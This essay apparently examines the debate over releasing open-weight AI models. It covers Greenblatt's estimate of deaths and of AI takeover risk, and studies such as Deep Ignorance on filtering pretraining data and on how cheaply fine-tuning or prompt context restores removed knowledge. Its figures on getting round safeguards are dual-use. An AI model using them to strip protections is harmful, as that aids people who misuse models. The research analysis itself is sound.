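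Biderman usually asks where a number comes from, and that is a good question here. Greenblatt believes his figure is close to what relevant experts think, but their opinion is not a measurement. Still, if his figure is 100 times too high, the releases would cause 1,000 deaths a year, and few people would accept that from any other product without a very good reason.

Greenblatt doubted that open weights bring enough economic benefit to make up for the damage. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, open weights would have to add 0.1% to 1% more to GDP than the same models would if they were closed.

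Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because it would reduce the risk of AI systems taking over. Researchers outside the companies can retrain an open-weight model and study its internals, and the public gets a clearer idea of what AI can do. He put the chance of a takeover at about 30%, and the expected share of people who would die from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%, or about 1.6 billion people. On these figures, which count only deaths, a year of releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the later toll by one part in 16,000.

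The framework Biderman helped write sets takeover aside as speculative, but Greenblatt's calculation favours release only because it includes takeover. Someone who accepts his estimate of the deaths and ignores takeover should therefore want these models kept closed. To avoid that conclusion, Biderman has to show that the estimate is much too high or that the other benefits of release are much larger than he thinks.

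The safety benefit is also uncertain. One reader found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and thought they mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish the small models and withhold the large ones without losing much safety research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain, though he expected researchers to move to larger models. He also thought the benefit would shrink substantially if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Biderman wanted the government to force companies to do something close to this.

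Greenblatt would not campaign for or against releases, which he called "a large tax in blood". He wanted developers to remove virology from the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third, and he wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. He expected to oppose open weights once models could speed up AI progress by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

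Many safety advocates now hold a position close to his. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral. It argues that AI will make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes any attack a thousand times worse, and that governments will clamp down after the first few victims. It adds that fighting for a ban before then would use up political influence that safety advocates need for the risk of AI takeover, which may come without warning. The essay admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt a small attack in time to serve as a warning.

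The campaign for open weights has grown well beyond EleutherAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July 2026 letter supporting open weights from 235 companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and, a little later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, but replied that it had never advocated a ban.

### Are closed models safer?

In June 2026 Biderman wrote on X that child sexual abuse material was the only example she knew of in which closed models are clearly safer. She also dismissed the story of WormGPT as a fraud. WormGPT was a chatbot that someone advertised to criminals in 2023, and it was reportedly built on EleutherAI's model GPT-J. Florian Brand, who writes about open models, doubted Biderman's one example and offered Grok as a counterexample. Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced sexualised images of children for users.

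Brand's example shows that a closed model is only as safe as its developer chooses to make it. Biderman has similarly criticised OpenAI for not monitoring its own AI agents. But xAI could still fix Grok for every user once the abuse became known, so her exception stands. It is a little too narrow, though, because the paper she co-wrote in 2024 found that open-weight models add considerable risk of sexual images of adults too.

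Hacking is a harder test of her claim. In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking skills had caused alarm in April. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he considered equally capable, had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm. "Black October", a rush of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, at the end of that month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument, but he admitted he was nervous and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

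One of his examples was a test in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. As Lambert points out, a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The rush of announcements is also ambiguous, because people who report flaws are usually trying to get them fixed. He thought open models helped keep a balance between attackers and defenders, which is close to Biderman's view that wide access won't favour attackers in the long run.

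Nothing in October refuted Biderman if "clearly safer" means that open-weight models have already done more damage than closed ones. Most of Lambert's evidence concerns flaws that people have found and are now fixing, and it doesn't compare attacks using the two kinds of model. But only the developer of a closed model could spot and cut off a customer building a site like Epoch AI's. That advantage matters more as models get better at hacking, so her June claim is a poor guide to what the next open-weight models will do.

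## What did Deep Ignorance show, and did it change her position?

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous questions, or to suppress dangerous knowledge, only after it has learned the subject. The knowledge remains in the model's weights, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to those weights, are usually enough to make it accessible again.

In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They tried to prevent models from learning about biological weapons by removing related documents from the training data and training models from scratch on the rest. This method, called pretraining data filtering, is the kind of precaution Seger and colleagues had favoured two years earlier. According to the paper's list of contributions,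 Biderman had the original idea and advised the project, while Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI and Stephen Casper of the Institute led the experiments and wrote much of the text.

### How the filter worked

The training data contained over 400 million documents, so the researchers needed a filter that used little computing power. They first used a simple program to look for about 6,000 terms that are common in papers related to bioweapons and rare elsewhere. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went into the training set without further checks. A small language model, fine-tuned to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, then checked the rest. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

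O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of general text followed by 50 billion tokens of more specialised material. One model learned from unfiltered data and the others from filtered data. All had the same design and amount of training, so the filter explains any difference between them.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their "Strong Filter" skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the general text. Their "Weak Filter" treated the general text the same way but used the small model to find and keep harmless documents in the specialised material.

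Deep Ignorance measured what the models had learned using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it passed 50%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together.

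The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without visible options. They scored well below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though not quite as low as models with the best safeguards added after training. Their general knowledge, reading and common sense hardly declined. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, reported that the Strong Filter slightly lowered general knowledge, and that the team was surprised the loss was so small given how much data they had discarded.

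Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut their model's score on a test of harmful abilities by 33% relative to chance and left its useful abilities intact. But Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's filtering of the data for gpt-oss had been ineffective. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but they can't easily check because companies rarely publish how much data they removed.

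### What it takes to undo the filter

Deep Ignorance mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But a small amount of fine-tuning brought the dangerous knowledge back in the circuit-broken models, even when the new text was Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A hospital or a law firm could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores.

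O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Full recovery would presumably take more than the 305 million tokens tested, although later papers sometimes quote 300 million as the amount that restores the knowledge.

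As a share of the original training, it is tiny:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a later study, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. That would not stop a group with even a little money, though it might stop someone who has downloaded a model out of curiosity and doesn't know how to train one.

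O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They thought the real obstacle would be finding good enough text, and pointed out that WMDP's datasets and tests had cost over $200,000. That sum is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay, because it includes writing exam questions that an attacker doesn't need. They guessed that an attacker would need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help, but admitted that nobody knows how good the text has to be.

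EleutherAI described the result as "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" and hoped it would be enough against people who lack data. Casper was less careful in a University of Oxford announcement. He said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", although further training did raise the scores in the experiments.

### What a filtered model can still do

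Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions about abstracts from biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt.

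In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness. They reasoned that an attacker who can give the model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model adds little. Biderman had used the same marginal-risk argument against the Llama 2 study. It is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial who had both models and the internet did much better than those who had only the internet. This is presumably because finding a document is easier than understanding and applying it.

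WMDP-Bio can't show how much this matters, because it tests knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project. The study also had no human participants. Filtering could lower a model's WMDP-Bio score by a lot and its uplift by only a little, so a control group would have been as useful here as in the studies Biderman criticised. By the standard she applied to the Llama 2 study, *Deep Ignorance* is evidence that filtering removes knowledge, but not yet evidence that it makes an attack less likely.

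The models were also small and not very capable, even for their size. On LessWrong, a reader of O'Brien's announcement argued that a smarter model might work out the missing facts from ordinary chemistry and biology, and that the only way to prevent this would be to make it worse at reasoning in general. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open problem. It is probably the most serious doubt about using the method on frontier models, which reason much better than any model trained on filtered data in public experiments.

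### Protein models and the doubts of 2026

The protein study, which the AI Security Institute published in October 2026, tested data filtering in protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers typically publish the weights, and some already filter viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

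Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked, and it worked better on larger models. Between the smallest size and the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that larger models will fill in the gaps by themselves, although a protein model with 3 billion parameters can't work out missing facts by reasoning, as a frontier chatbot might.

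The protection was uneven across virus families. Most of the loss in predictive ability came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the filter had worsened predictions about mutations.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size, and even for the largest model the computing cost only $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, restoring performance in a model 100 times larger than the largest would cost around $8,000. Extrapolating from proteins to chatbots is unreliable, but $8,000 is not much for a group that can afford to run a model that big, and computing gets cheaper every year.

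The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the study, calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. The data company Scale and its academic partners had found that harmful knowledge could persist in Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, after filtering, and that common techniques could recover it.

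Better methods may exist. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the data, but at regular intervals during training they also used some of those documents to push the model away from predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

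| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The trend is good, but the amounts are small. Two million tokens is about 20 novels' worth of text and roughly 0.01% of the largest model's training data.

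The column for filtering alone is harder to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens, whereas the models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted for 300 million. The experiments differ in subject and model size, but the most important difference is probably what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, and a model may learn the vocabulary and style of a field long before it can pass an exam in it. A claim that a safeguard withstands a certain number of tokens therefore means little without knowing which test was used.

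By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien himself had come to worry that his work had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, as he wrote on LessWrong (O'Brien, 2026). He now thinks the paper should have stressed that filtering is insufficient for open-weight models. A reader who had seen little from open-weight developers about filtering asked which companies he meant. O'Brien thinks these developers have barely begun to invest in even this limited method. He also thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve.

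Casper and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in March. They wrote that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make removing it onerous. Casper's co-authors include Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper that argued for restriction, and Rishi Bommasani, who wrote the marginal-risk paper with Biderman and others. People who had disagreed about whether to publish weights thus agreed that nobody yet knows how to make them safe once published.

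### Did Biderman change her mind?

*Deep Ignorance* looks at first like a reversal of Biderman's position. In 2023 and early 2024 she disputed the evidence that language models help people make bioweapons, and in 2025 she co-authored this paper on a safeguard against that risk.

Deep Ignorance gives limited support to the idea that Biderman came to accept the threat as real. It opens with warnings from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI about their own models, then says that open-weight models create unique risks. EleutherAI's post adds that safeguards become more important as these models approach the frontier. But seven of the paper's ten authors were affiliated with the AI Security Institute, and the opening repeats the companies' warnings without new evidence that models help attackers. EleutherAI said it chose biology partly because "biorisk is a commonly cited threat", and people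 persuaded of the threat would probably have put it more strongly.

Biderman's own statements give even less sign that she changed her position. When Biderman (2025) announced the study on Bluesky on 12 August, she asked, "Are you afraid of LLMs teaching people how to build bioweapons?" and suggested not teaching LLMs about bioweapons. She was addressing other people's fear and didn't say that she shared it. On 24 July, she had complained on the same site about people who make careers out of papers with scary headlines about AI risks. She wrote that a minor change to the experiment would have produced a headline that wasn't scary. She didn't name any papers, but she had made much the same objection to the Llama 2 study.

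Biderman gave other reasons for the work in an interview with Fortune. According to Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, the idea of not teaching a model about bioweapons had long intrigued her. She said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could do such research but were "incredibly secretive", and that publishing it "enables more people to do better". She was also angry about what she called OpenAI's story that its training data is too vast for anyone to know what is in it. Her team had searched 400 million documents in a day and a half, showing that a small organisation can inspect its data. This motive was not new, since she had called access to companies' training data a "no-brainer" in January 2024.

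More plausibly, she was answering the claim that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, while staying agnostic about whether models will help people cause mass harm. Her published position on safeguards did change, but only in degree. In 2024 she and her co-authors wrote that users can fine-tune safeguards away, and in 2025 she helped show that one safeguard, the filter, is much harder to remove than the rest. Neither she nor her co-authors claimed that it would stop a determined attacker.

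That fits well with a third possibility, that she wanted to offer worried critics a remedy that keeps the weights open. EleutherAI comes close to saying so. In its post, it complains that researchers keep trying to adapt safeguards designed for closed models, and proposes to start from the "philosophical desires and technological needs of the open AI community". Biderman makes the same offer in her question on Bluesky, that someone afraid of what a model might teach people can change what it learns and still publish it.

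This offer doesn't contradict her earlier demand for evidence. A licensing law could put small developers out of business, so it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before passing one. A filter that adds less than 1% to the computation and does little measurable harm to the model needs much less justification, and someone can support using it without believing that a disaster is imminent.

Her words are therefore evidence that she shifted her emphasis from criticising the evidence for a danger to building a precaution that takes few resources. They don't show that she now believes in the danger. In June 2026 she gave her only example of a danger that closed models clearly reduce, and it was unrelated to biology.

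O'Brien's view of the danger did change. In the same post, he recalled arguing in 2025 that fine-tuning was not a big deal, because models gave no obvious uplift to attackers who already had search tools or relevant data. He now thinks he relied too much on what chatbots could do that summer. He wrote that he knows how to code and still gets tremendous uplift from the AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An expert programmer's experience is weak evidence about novices in a biology laboratory, but it persuaded him to give up an argument close to the one Biderman had been making since 2023.
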